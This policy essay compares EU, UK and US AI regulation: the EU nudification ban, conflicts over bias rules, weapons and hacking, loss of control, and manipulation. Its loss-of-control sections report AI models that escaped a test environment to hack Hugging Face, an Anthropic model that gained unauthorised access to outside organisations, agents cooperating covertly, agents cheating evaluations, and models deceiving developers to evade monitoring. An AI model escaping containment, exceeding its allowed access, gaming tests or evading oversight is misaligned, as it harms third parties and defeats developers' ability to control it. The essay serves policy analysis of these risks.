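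Lawmakers chose the ban, citing "an urgent need for an explicit regulatory prohibition" in the amendments to the AI Act that they passed in July (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). It took effect on 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for larger companies and lower for small and medium-sized ones. That percentage is more than twice the one for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models.

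The ban applies before release, since it forbids companies to put certain systems on the market. It covers systems built to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images made without consent, and also general systems like Grok. A general system is banned only if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against them.

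Lawmakers listed possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. A provider's measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to bypass the safeguards in foreseeable ways.

While lawmakers were still negotiating, Seck and Maier pointed out that many of Grok's images showed women in bikinis and might escape a ban. The final text does exclude partly nude pictures that do not reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity. Because the ban applies to AI systems, a company that released only a model for others to build into products might argue that the duty fell on those who built the products. xAI could hardly make that argument about Grok, which it offers to the public itself.

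Vergnolle doubts that adding new provisions is better than vigorously enforcing the old ones. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) gives some support to that view. It found that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU in the first days of the ban.

Supporters of a short list for the Code can reasonably prefer this kind of law. The ban applies to weak models as well as advanced ones, and a company can't avoid it by deciding that the harm isn't systemic. But lawmakers wrote it only after the images had spread, because existing laws gave xAI no clear duty to prevent them. They have written no similar ban for bias, and the same amendments delayed the high-risk rules for recruitment systems by 16 months. Until those rules apply, EU law relies mainly on the rules for models with systemic risk to make a developer look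 for a salary gap before release, apart from the DSA's duties on the largest services. A signatory of the Code may decide that the gap is not a systemic risk.

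## Can one model satisfy both the EU and the US rules on bias?

Suppose a signatory of the Code keeps the salary gap on its list of systemic risks and retrains its model until it suggests the same salary for men and women. The company also sells the model to American federal agencies, which may not buy models that manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Complying with the European rule would almost certainly not break the American one, because a candidate's name is no reason to suggest a different salary. The two rules are harder to reconcile when groups do differ on average.

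### The two texts side by side

| | The EU's Code | The US order and memo |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | The most advanced general-purpose models on the EU market | Language models that federal agencies buy, however weak |
| Fault | "Discriminatory bias", as a possible source of systemic risk | Untruthful answers, and partisan or ideological judgments |
| Does intent matter? | No | Yes for partisan judgments, no for untruthful answers |
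| How large must the problem be? | Large enough to affect the EU market significantly | No minimum |
| What excuses the developer? | A good case that the risk is not systemic, or is acceptable | For partisan judgments, that the user prompted them or can readily find them |

The EU and US texts use different vocabulary, but both cover false answers and unequal ones. The list of model tendencies that Samwald and colleagues wrote for the Code includes a tendency to "hallucinate" or produce misinformation, immediately before discriminatory bias, so a European assessor has reason to object to both. Trump's definition of DEI includes discrimination by race or sex, so a US contracting officer can object to unequal answers as well as false ones.

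The EU and US rules conflict directly only if one requires something that the other forbids in the same product. In most rows of the table, the rules differ without conflicting, so a company can comply with both by meeting the stricter one.

A company could also use a separate system prompt to give a federal agency its own version of the model. The Office of Management and Budget lets agencies ask vendors whether they offer "customizable system instructions". Developers already supply CAISI with separate versions for testing.

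Separate instructions would work less well in Europe. Under the Code, a developer should consider the software around its model as far as it can foresee that software, so a European system prompt could count as a safeguard in the developer's own chat app. But a recruitment firm that rents the model may write its own instructions. To protect that firm's applicants, the developer would probably have to correct the model itself. It would then have to either sell the corrected model to the US government too or maintain two models.

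### Does the adjustment correct an error or introduce one?

Trump thinks a developer who adjusts a model to make its answers about groups more equal is putting a preferred outcome ahead of the truth. EU lawmakers regard unequal treatment as a fault that developers should find and correct.

Trump's July 2025 order applied his argument only to government purchases. A year later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces federal consumer protection law, proposed applying a similar argument to the private market. In a draft policy statement, it warns that companies may be deceiving consumers if they distort a model's answers to pursue undisclosed ideological objectives. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that the FTC said training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers might break the law.

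*FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington on Inside Privacy, makes the theory look narrower. A company deceives people if it deliberately designs a model to pursue an undisclosed objective that users don't expect. Errors caused by the limits of the technology generally raise less concern. A company may reduce its liability by telling users about the objective, but it can't bury the disclosure in its terms of service.

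Under this distinction, the FTC would have little reason to object if a model suggests lower salaries for women because of patterns in its training data, since nobody intended the gap. Oddly, it could have more reason to object if the developer trains the gap away without disclosing it, because that change is intentional. The developer could reply that users expect advice to depend on their qualifications, so the correction brings the model closer to their expectations.

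In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, accuses the FTC of falsely claiming that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate. It says more than a decade of research contradicts this. The criticism is fair if the FTC means what Reuters reported, but weaker if the FTC's main concern is concealment, as Covington describes.

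Part of the disagreement is about what "accurate" means. A model trained on records of past pay offers may predict the next offer very well and still give a woman poor advice about what to ask for. The unadjusted model's answers can't be used to determine which figure is right, because they also depend on human choices about what data to use and which answers to reward. Someone has to compare the answers with an outside standard, such as official statistics for a factual question or job performance for a hiring decision.

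### A factual question about group differences

A contracting officer would object if the model, asked "Do women earn less than men, and why?", hid the difference in average pay or presented a disputed explanation as settled. The FTC similarly warns that a developer might distort a factual answer "to correct what the developer believes are 'historical injustices' in the facts". Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* quotes this warning but says the FTC sensationalises the danger.

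A European assessor would object if the model treated an average as a fact about every woman, for example by saying that women are worse at negotiating and should expect less. The assessor would have no reason to want the model to hide the statistics. The Code's examples of risks include false content and harm to freedom of information, so a model that refused all questions about these statistics could create a problem in Europe too.

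An answer can satisfy both the EU and US rules by stating the size of the pay gap, citing the source, explaining how much of the gap researchers attribute to occupation and working hours, and saying what remains disputed. The US truth-seeking principle includes acknowledging uncertainty, and nothing in the Code discourages it.

### A request to rank job applicants

A ranking that ignores the applicant's name satisfies both governments. If the model ranks an applicant lower after someone changes only the name from a man's to a woman's, both officials should object to sex discrimination. The European assessor would also need to show that this happens on a large enough scale, and the American officer might struggle to prove that the developer intended it.

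Ignoring names doesn't guarantee equal results, though. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and a recruitment platform asks the model to choose 100 people for interview. The model ignores names but favours applicants without career breaks, so it chooses 60 men and 40 women.

The European assessor might still object. EU equality law restricts criteria that look neutral but put one sex at a disadvantage, unless the employer can justify them. The developer could respond in two ways:

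- **Ignore career breaks for everyone.** If breaks reveal little about ability, this makes the ranking fairer and more accurate, and the American officer should have no complaint.
- **Require the model to choose 50 women.** The American officer could call this a preferred outcome built into the model. The European assessor would have little ground to demand it, because EU law itself limits how far employers may favour one sex.

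The rules come closest to a direct conflict if career breaks are a weak but real predictor of performance. Ignoring them would help women and make the ranking slightly less accurate. A European assessor might decide that such a weak predictor couldn't justify the disadvantage to women, while an American officer might decide that the developer had sacrificed accuracy to an agenda. Disclosure might not resolve this, because the neutrality principle makes an exception for judgments that users can readily find, but the truth-seeking principle does not. However, a ranking is partly a judgment about what an employer values, so the officer would first have to show that the truth-seeking principle applied to it.

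### A request for pictures of a historical group

One example in Trump's 2025 order on "woke" AI is a request for a picture of Vikings that produces people from several continents. A US purchasing officer would therefore object to such a picture if the developer had caused it deliberately. However, the order's purchasing rules apply to language models, and agencies that buy image generators need to use the memo's guidance only "where practicable".

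A European assessor would have no reason to prefer the invented picture. Non-discrimination doesn't require a false account of who the Vikings were, and an invented picture could count as misinformation. A picture based on the historical evidence satisfies both the EU and the US rules.

A request for a picture of "a surgeon" has no historically correct answer. If the model always draws a white man, a European assessor might see discriminatory bias, and the developer might instruct it to vary race and sex. Trump's definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", so on a literal reading the American officer could object to that instruction. The developer could probably satisfy the officer by publishing the instruction or letting users switch it off.

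The instruction would also have to apply to surgeons but not to Vikings. Samwald and colleagues recognise that reducing a risk without damaging a model's useful abilities takes more technical effort than a cruder method. A developer that used the cruder method here could break the American rule while trying to meet the European one.

### The order against Colorado's law

In 2024, Colorado passed a law to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", including in employment. Trump made the sharpest official statement of the conflict when he criticized this law in a December 2025 executive order. He wrote that it "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid treating protected groups differently or affecting them differently.

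The order gives no example of such a result. The argument is weak for different treatment, since a model can ignore an applicant's sex without stating anything false. It is stronger for different effects, which American lawyers call disparate impact. In the career-break example, a company that feared a lawsuit over the 60 men and 40 women might adjust the ranking until the numbers matched, even if the original criterion was good.

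Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the commerce secretary to identify laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs", and the FTC to explain when federal law overrides such laws. States with these laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order did not itself change any state law, as the law firm Pillsbury pointed out.

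Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had already written to congressional leaders to protest against the threat to the state's funding. He conceded that the law had much room for improvement, according to KUNC's *Trump cites Colorado in new executive order* (2025). Odette Williamson of the National Consumer Law Center argued that states had to stop "digital redlining", in which automated systems shut some groups out of services such as credit (*E.O. Ignores that U.S. Constitution Preserves States’ Role as First Responder*). Preventing this is a good reason to have such a law, but it doesn't answer the charge about false results. The centre responded to that charge in later comments to the FTC, where it denied that correcting bias makes a system less accurate.

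The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also shared Trump's concern. It told the FTC that state AI bills could force companies to carry speech they disagree with or censor speech they would otherwise carry. It blamed much of Colorado's trouble on the "disparate impact" standard.

### What happened to the law

xAI sued to block the law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department followed on 24 April. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026) reports that the department objected to compelled speech and to duties that made companies take account of race and sex. According to LawFuel, a legal news site, the federal government had never before tried to invalidate a state AI law. On 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement. Both sides had asked for this, so the judge did not have to decide whether the law forced models to produce false results.

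xAI's lawsuit is compatible with its signature of the Code's safety chapter, because a signatory may conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk, whereas Colorado's law imposed a duty to prevent it.

Colorado's legislators replaced the law by large majorities, and Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on 14 May. It removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). The new rules apply when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about people. They require transparency and documentation and give consumers certain rights (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Companies can still face claims over discriminatory decisions. The law also voids contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of such tools (Holland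 & Knight, 2026).

Trump's order explains only part of the retreat. Polis had invited revisions when he signed the original law, and legislators had already delayed it once. According to LexBlog, the substance of the changes came mainly from business pressure and the governor's working group, while the federal challenge affected their speed.

The repeal did not end the federal objection. In its July proposal, the FTC still used Colorado as its example of a state that pushes companies to alter their models' answers, and argued that federal law overrides such a law where the two conflict. Covington's summary cites the replacement law, under which AI companies may be liable for discriminatory results when customers use their products. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), which eight other organisations signed, urged the FTC to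 withdraw the proposal. The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version.

Colorado's new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's case delays it. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that in October enforcement was still suspended and the case was continuing.

The EU is in a different position from Colorado, because an American agency can't override European law. But the FTC's theory of deception could apply to any model sold in the United States, regardless of why the developer changed it. A company that corrected its model to satisfy the AI Office and sold the same version to American consumers might have to tell them about the correction.

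### What would show a real conflict

The EU and US rules would directly conflict only if both governments objected to the same behaviour in the same version of a model. For example, the AI Office might require a developer to change how its model ranks applicants, and a US federal agency might then end its contract because of that change, which it could learn about from the vendor's disclosures under the memo. The lost contract would show a conflict only if the agency gave the change as its reason, because contracts can also be lost over other issues, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses shows.

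An FTC case could also provide evidence, if the agency accused a company of deception for correcting a bias that the AI Office had told it to correct. The accusation alone would not show that the two sets of rules conflict, because the company could have obeyed both governments if a prominent notice to American users would have satisfied the FTC.

Developers could test part of the disagreement without waiting for a regulator, by retraining a model to close the salary gap and comparing the old and new versions on factual questions about pay, history and group differences. If the new version gave more false answers, and other methods of retraining had the same effect, the results would support Trump's argument. If the new version's answers were just as accurate, an American officer would find it hard to argue that closing the gap had made the model less truthful.

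## Where the three overlap, and the dispute over loss of control and manipulation

The European and American rules on bias are worded differently, but a developer could usually comply with both. The frameworks also differ on several other harms. The table compares the EU's Code, the British and American testing bodies and the US purchasing rules.

"Required" means companies or agencies must assess the harm. "Required to consider" means a company must think about it but may then drop it. "Studied" means the testing body works on it. "Excluded" means the government has ruled it out as a focus.

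| Harm | EU: the Code | UK: AISI | US: CAISI | US: purchasing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Required | Studied | Studied | Unmentioned |
| Cyber offence | Required | Studied | Studied | Unmentioned |
| Loss of control | Required | Studied | Studied a little, but not among its tasks | Unmentioned |
| Harmful manipulation | Required | Studied | Unmentioned | Unmentioned |
| Child abuse and intimate images | Required to consider | Studied (child abuse) | Unmentioned | Unmentioned |
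| Discrimination | Required to consider | Excluded | Unmentioned | Required by the Energy Department |
| Privacy | Required to consider | Unmentioned | Unmentioned | Required by the Energy Department |
| Ideological neutrality | Unmentioned | Excluded | Unmentioned | Required |
| Foreign state narratives | Unmentioned | Unmentioned | Studied | Unmentioned |

AISI has two "excluded" entries because British ministers ruled out a focus on "bias" without saying whether they meant discrimination or political slant. A harm that a framework doesn't name may still come under another heading. If a foreign government used a model to mislead French voters, for example, the Code would treat this as harmful manipulation.

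The EU's publicity can make rights look more secure than they are. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the four specified risks, although a signatory may drop the former.

### The common ground: weapons and hacking

The EU, the UK and the US all assess whether frontier models could help people with weapons or hacking. Under the Code, a model poses a CBRN risk if it makes such weapons much easier to develop or use, or makes an attack much worse. AISI and CAISI ask roughly the same question when they test how much a model would help an attacker.

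The three frameworks overlap most on hacking and on chemical and biological weapons. Lutnick named these risks in CAISI's instructions, and AISI includes them in its research agenda. The EU's Code covers them too, along with radiological and nuclear weapons. In the US, those last two fall under the TRAINS Taskforce, whose remit has included nuclear security since the government set it up in 2024.

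Agreement is easier here because no political party defends nerve agents or attacks on hospitals, and because the evidence on hacking keeps growing. The Straits Times reports that Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyber attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. He also said there was evidence that AI had assisted a recent attack on the work and pensions ministry. The official account, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), says more cautiously that investigations were continuing but that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools.

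The two testing bodies used different hacking tasks, but both found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, trailed the best closed models.

Companies have not always tested properly for these shared dangers. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported "substantive testing" for dangerous capabilities linked to biological or cyber terrorism. CSET wrote this in the month the Code came out, so the figure reflects testing done before the Code.

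### Loss of control: required in Europe, studied in Britain

Evaluators testing a model's hacking ability usually check whether it can break into a system when told to. To test for loss of control, they look at what the model does without being told to, and whether its operators would notice and could stop it. They might give an AI agent a task that it can finish only by breaking a rule, then see whether it breaks the rule and hides the fact.

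The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. It lists several ways this could happen, including a model copying itself, improving itself or evading human oversight. Every signatory of the safety chapter must assess this risk.

In Britain, AISI's directors now treat loss of control as urgent. In their letter to Burnham, they wrote that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, so the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They also warned, according to The Straits Times, that today's safety techniques already have serious weaknesses and that nobody has good evidence they would work on much more powerful models.

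Burnham adopted much of this. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he called on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The first of his four proposed guardrails is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. This is close to the Code's definition, but the Code obliges companies to address the problem, while AISI can only study it and advise.

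### Loss of control in the United States

CAISI's six official tasks do not mention loss of control, but its published work touches on it. Its staff have written about AI agents that cheat in evaluations, a milder case of a model reaching a goal by means its operators did not intend. In January 2026, CAISI asked companies and researchers for information on securing AI agents, including agents that pursue the wrong goals even when nobody has attacked them. The 2025 AI Action Plan also directed the Pentagon's research agency to work with CAISI on methods for controlling AI systems.

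CAISI's published evaluations of DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 tested whether an outsider could hijack an agent, not whether an agent would evade its operators on its own. CAISI may have tested the latter in private. The public is unlikely to find out soon, because CAISI has stopped publishing research and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

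In September 2026, President Trump called AI risks a "hoax" and claimed that efforts to limit the technology were part of a conspiracy. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he also described himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, writes that Trump had recast the debate about AI safety in "starkly personal terms".

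Trump himself ordered the classified hacking tests, so his government does not treat all AI risks as a hoax. His officials evidently believe that a capable model is dangerous in an attacker's hands. His scepticism about rogue AI can also be defended better than he defended it. The worst forecasts concern models that do not exist yet, AISI's directors call themselves "highly uncertain", and rules written for imagined models could hold back useful ones.

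### The state laws on catastrophic harm

California and New York have put loss of control into law while the president dismisses it. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

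- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carried out a cyber attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The third item is close to what the Code calls loss of control. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also assess the risks of models they use only internally and send summaries of those assessments to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months.

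New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The version legislators first passed defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a CBRN weapon or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. That version would have covered many cases of loss of control without naming it. Hochul and the legislators then agreed on amendments that bring the law much closer to California's from January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

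Both states therefore cover three of the Code's four specified risks. Neither counts manipulation, discrimination or invasions of privacy as catastrophic harm, and their thresholds would exclude most cases of all three. A company that complies with SB 53 will have done much of the work needed to follow the Code on weapons, hacking and loss of control, but none of the work needed on rights.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test of scope

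In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when the models escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a real company. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July. The breach was serious, but its immediate consequences were limited.

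Observers told Booth that the breach was the first real case of loss of control, but others are less sure how to classify it. SaferAI, a French non-profit, called it a warning shot on two of the Code's four specified risks (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). But its policy lead, Chloé Touzet, put loss of control among the risks that regulators should not neglect just because no visible "warning shot" had occurred (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

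Both labels seem right, because the models needed hacking skills to break in and used them on a target that nobody had given them. A framework that measures only hacking would have shown that the models were capable of such an attack, but not that they might launch one unprompted or that the test environment would fail to contain them. Lutnick had told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, and after July it was hard to argue that loss of control was not one of them.

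#### The response in Washington

The White House said little in public at first. *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026) reported on 23 July that the White House was monitoring the incident. Less than two weeks later, it completed its voluntary testing framework, which an official described as a set of hacking tests.

Congress was more alarmed, and members demanded urgent action to find out what had happened and prevent a repeat, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Some lawmakers proposed requiring a "kill switch" to let developers suspend or shut down a model that poses a severe risk. That would help only if the developer noticed the problem in time. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026), a commentary for CSIS, blames both frontier developers' security practices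 and the American structures for overseeing AI.

The breach is of a kind that California's SB 53 covers, but it may not have been severe enough. The models carried out a cyber attack and evaded their developer's control, but there are no reports of deaths or of damage anywhere near $1 billion. SB 53 also requires developers to report one kind of incident even if nobody is hurt. This is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents' covert cooperation, which Hiscott and colleagues describe, might qualify, though OpenAI could dispute whether it was deception under the law.

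#### The response in London

The British government does not appear to have published a direct response to the breach, but its plans of 12 October address incidents much like it. The Cabinet Office said that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Ministers would also look at how to identify and report near misses.

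Reporting near misses would cover incidents that the American thresholds leave out. An agent that escapes from a test and does little damage may reveal as much about a developer's controls as one that shuts down a hospital. But a reporting duty needs to define "near miss" clearly, or companies will report either every odd result or almost nothing. The Cabinet Office left such details to be discussed later with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry out the measures.

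#### The response in Brussels, and the exemption for testing

The EU had included both hacking and loss of control in its Code a year before the breach, but the Commission could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August. Soares quotes the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complaining that Europe's response "has been silence". The next day, 31 July, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In a separate incident, one of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

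Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, who did not name the companies, said the first requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring how people use models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

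The Commission may not have the authority to punish a bad answer to that question. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the investigation raises doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model is on the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for such work before release.

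Without the exemption, researchers might have to meet legal requirements even for models they delete the same day. The exemption makes sense if an unreleased model can't hurt anyone outside the laboratory, but in July a test itself caused the harm, before the question of releasing the model arose. The EU has the longest list of harms of the three, but it may still have missed this one because most of the duties it imposes depend on a release.

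Several arguments suggest that the Act applies anyway. According to Stan, one of the two models was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe, the model was on the market and OpenAI had duties concerning it. In its guidelines, the European Commission also treats a model's life as beginning with its main training run, so a developer has to consider risks that arise before release. And a developer has to inform the Commission once it knows that a model still in development will count among the most advanced, which would be odd if the Act applied only to models already on sale.

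These arguments are strongest for a model that the developer sells or intends to sell, and weak for one that it builds as an experiment and never releases. The exemption does not cover testing in "real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and the models' attack on Hugging Face was unplanned. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could well read the exemption literally.

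The same uncertainty affects incident reporting. In Lawfare's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. OpenAI told the AI Office about that breach. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, it filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" incident, which was discovered later. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

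California's rule on internal use avoids part of this problem because developers have to assess even models they use only in-house. Huxiu reports that developing a model also triggers duties under an Illinois law. However, the main disclosure duties in these state laws still depend on deployment.

### Manipulation: a specified risk in Europe

The three governments disagree more about manipulation than about loss of control. The Code requires every signatory to assess whether its model could help someone strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. The drafters were most concerned about long conversations and about people who can't tell that someone is influencing them. In March 2026, the Signatory Taskforce, where the AI Office meets companies that have signed the Code, discussed how to assess this risk.

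Manipulation is difficult to assess because persuasion is often legitimate. A doctor who talks a patient out of smoking changes that person's beliefs and behaviour, as does a politician who wins an argument. Beyond counting how many people change their minds, an evaluator therefore needs some sign that the influence is harmful, such as false claims, hidden motives or the exploitation of someone's weaknesses.

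The EU also has rules for finished products. The AI Act bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. Since 2 August 2026, providers have also had to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface told Soares that AI has "significant persuasive power, even when users know they're talking to a chatbot". If so, the model still needs to be tested even when users know they are talking to an AI.

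### What the British experiments found

The best evidence on persuasion comes from a study by the UK's AI Security Institute and academic partners. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British participants and 19 language models. Each participant stated their view on one of 707 political issues, talked to a model that argued for a particular side, and then stated their view again. The researchers compared the change in views with that in a control group. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

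Using bigger models or tailoring arguments to each person had fairly small effects in this study, though many people expect the danger to come from these. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and instructions on how to argue raised it by as much as 27%. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

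Evaluators can measure the loss of accuracy. If a more persuasive version of a model also makes more false claims, a company can set a limit on those claims without deciding which political opinions are acceptable.

In the study, special training made a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. A developer could therefore argue that manipulation, like discrimination, is not "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models. The EU Code's drafters made discrimination optional for that reason but kept manipulation compulsory. Scale and speed may justify the difference, since one actor could run millions of persuasive conversations within days, but a recruitment model can also repeat a bias millions of times.

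The experiments are a limited guide to real politics. The researchers paid people to take part in the conversations, whereas a voter can leave the chat. The models are also old, and newer ones may persuade better, although the results suggest that their developers' training choices would matter more than their size.

### Why the US government stays away from the subject

The Trump administration objects on principle to this kind of work, because officials who decide which messages are manipulative could use that power against their opponents. On his first day back in office, Trump signed an order accusing the previous government of infringing Americans' freedom of speech under the guise of fighting misinformation. The same view led to the instruction to remove misinformation from NIST's risk framework and to CAISI's silence on persuasion in general.

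That objection applies much better to censoring speech than to measuring a model. AISI counted false claims in an experiment without restricting anyone's speech, and CAISI did something similar when it tested DeepSeek's models for Chinese state narratives. But CAISI's tasks would not cover an American company or campaign that used a model to mislead voters, although the Code's definition of harmful manipulation would if the deception were on a large enough scale.

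### How three developers treat manipulation

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have drawn different conclusions in their own policies. OpenAI once tracked persuasion as a possible catastrophic risk, and in 2024 it rated GPT-4o's text as borderline "medium" on its scale. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards before release. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

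Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the framework's threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and it then needs further safeguards.

Anthropic recognised the danger of highly persuasive models in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but said in the 2024 and 2025 versions that the capability was not understood well enough to include in its commitments. Its usage policy deals with specific abuses. In 2025 it relaxed a broad ban on political content but kept prohibitions on deceiving voters, disrupting democratic processes and targeting voters for campaigns.

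OpenAI's approach lets a company see real misuse and close the accounts responsible. It works less well for a model that anyone can download, or for slow influence that no user intended. A threshold like Google DeepMind's makes the company look for the ability before release, but the British experiments suggest that evaluators might underestimate it if they test only the ordinary version of a model and not one trained to persuade.

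All three companies have signed the Code's safety chapter, so in Europe they must assess manipulation and define tiers for it, regardless of their own policies. This includes OpenAI, which dropped manipulation from its own framework.

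## Could the three accept one safety standard?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic compete for the same customers, so each would accept a costly safety test more readily if its rivals had to pass it too. A common standard would need a list of harms, tests for each one, thresholds for passing, and someone to judge the results. A licensing scheme would also need an authority that can refuse a release. The EU's AI Office has that power in its own market, but the UK's AISI and the US's CAISI do not.

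The disagreement over scope affects some of these parts much more than others.

| Part of the standard | Effect of the disagreement over scope |
|---|---|
| List of harms | Large: the three agree on hacking and on chemical and biological weapons, but not on rights |
| Tests | Small: evaluators can plan, run and score a test of salary advice much as they would a test of hacking |
| Thresholds | Large for rights: someone would have to decide how much bias is too much |
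| Judge | Moderate: the NSA can judge a hacking test but has no obvious expertise in discrimination |

### What the testing bodies already do together

In November 2024 ten members, including the EU, the UK and the US, formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A year later they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made AISI its coordinator, as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reported. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI wants the network to advance practices that "reflect American values" and will keep advocating US interests there.

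*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied the network's three published joint tests and found no later one. The first was a pilot in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, covered hacking and how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third, in July 2025, was about AI agents, and the US did not take part. Half of it dealt with hacking and the other half with fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). The institutes of Singapore and South Korea then ran a further test of data leaks during 12 routine office tasks (*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026). So government testers can work together on privacy as well as on catastrophes, though the US did not take part in the privacy tests.

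These exercises are still far from a standard. The organisers of the third exercise were more interested in improving their methods than in the models' results, and they set no pass mark. The work was also divided unequally. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools, while the EU's AI Office ran tests that others had designed. If the same happened with a common standard, the AI Office would enforce tests it had little part in choosing.

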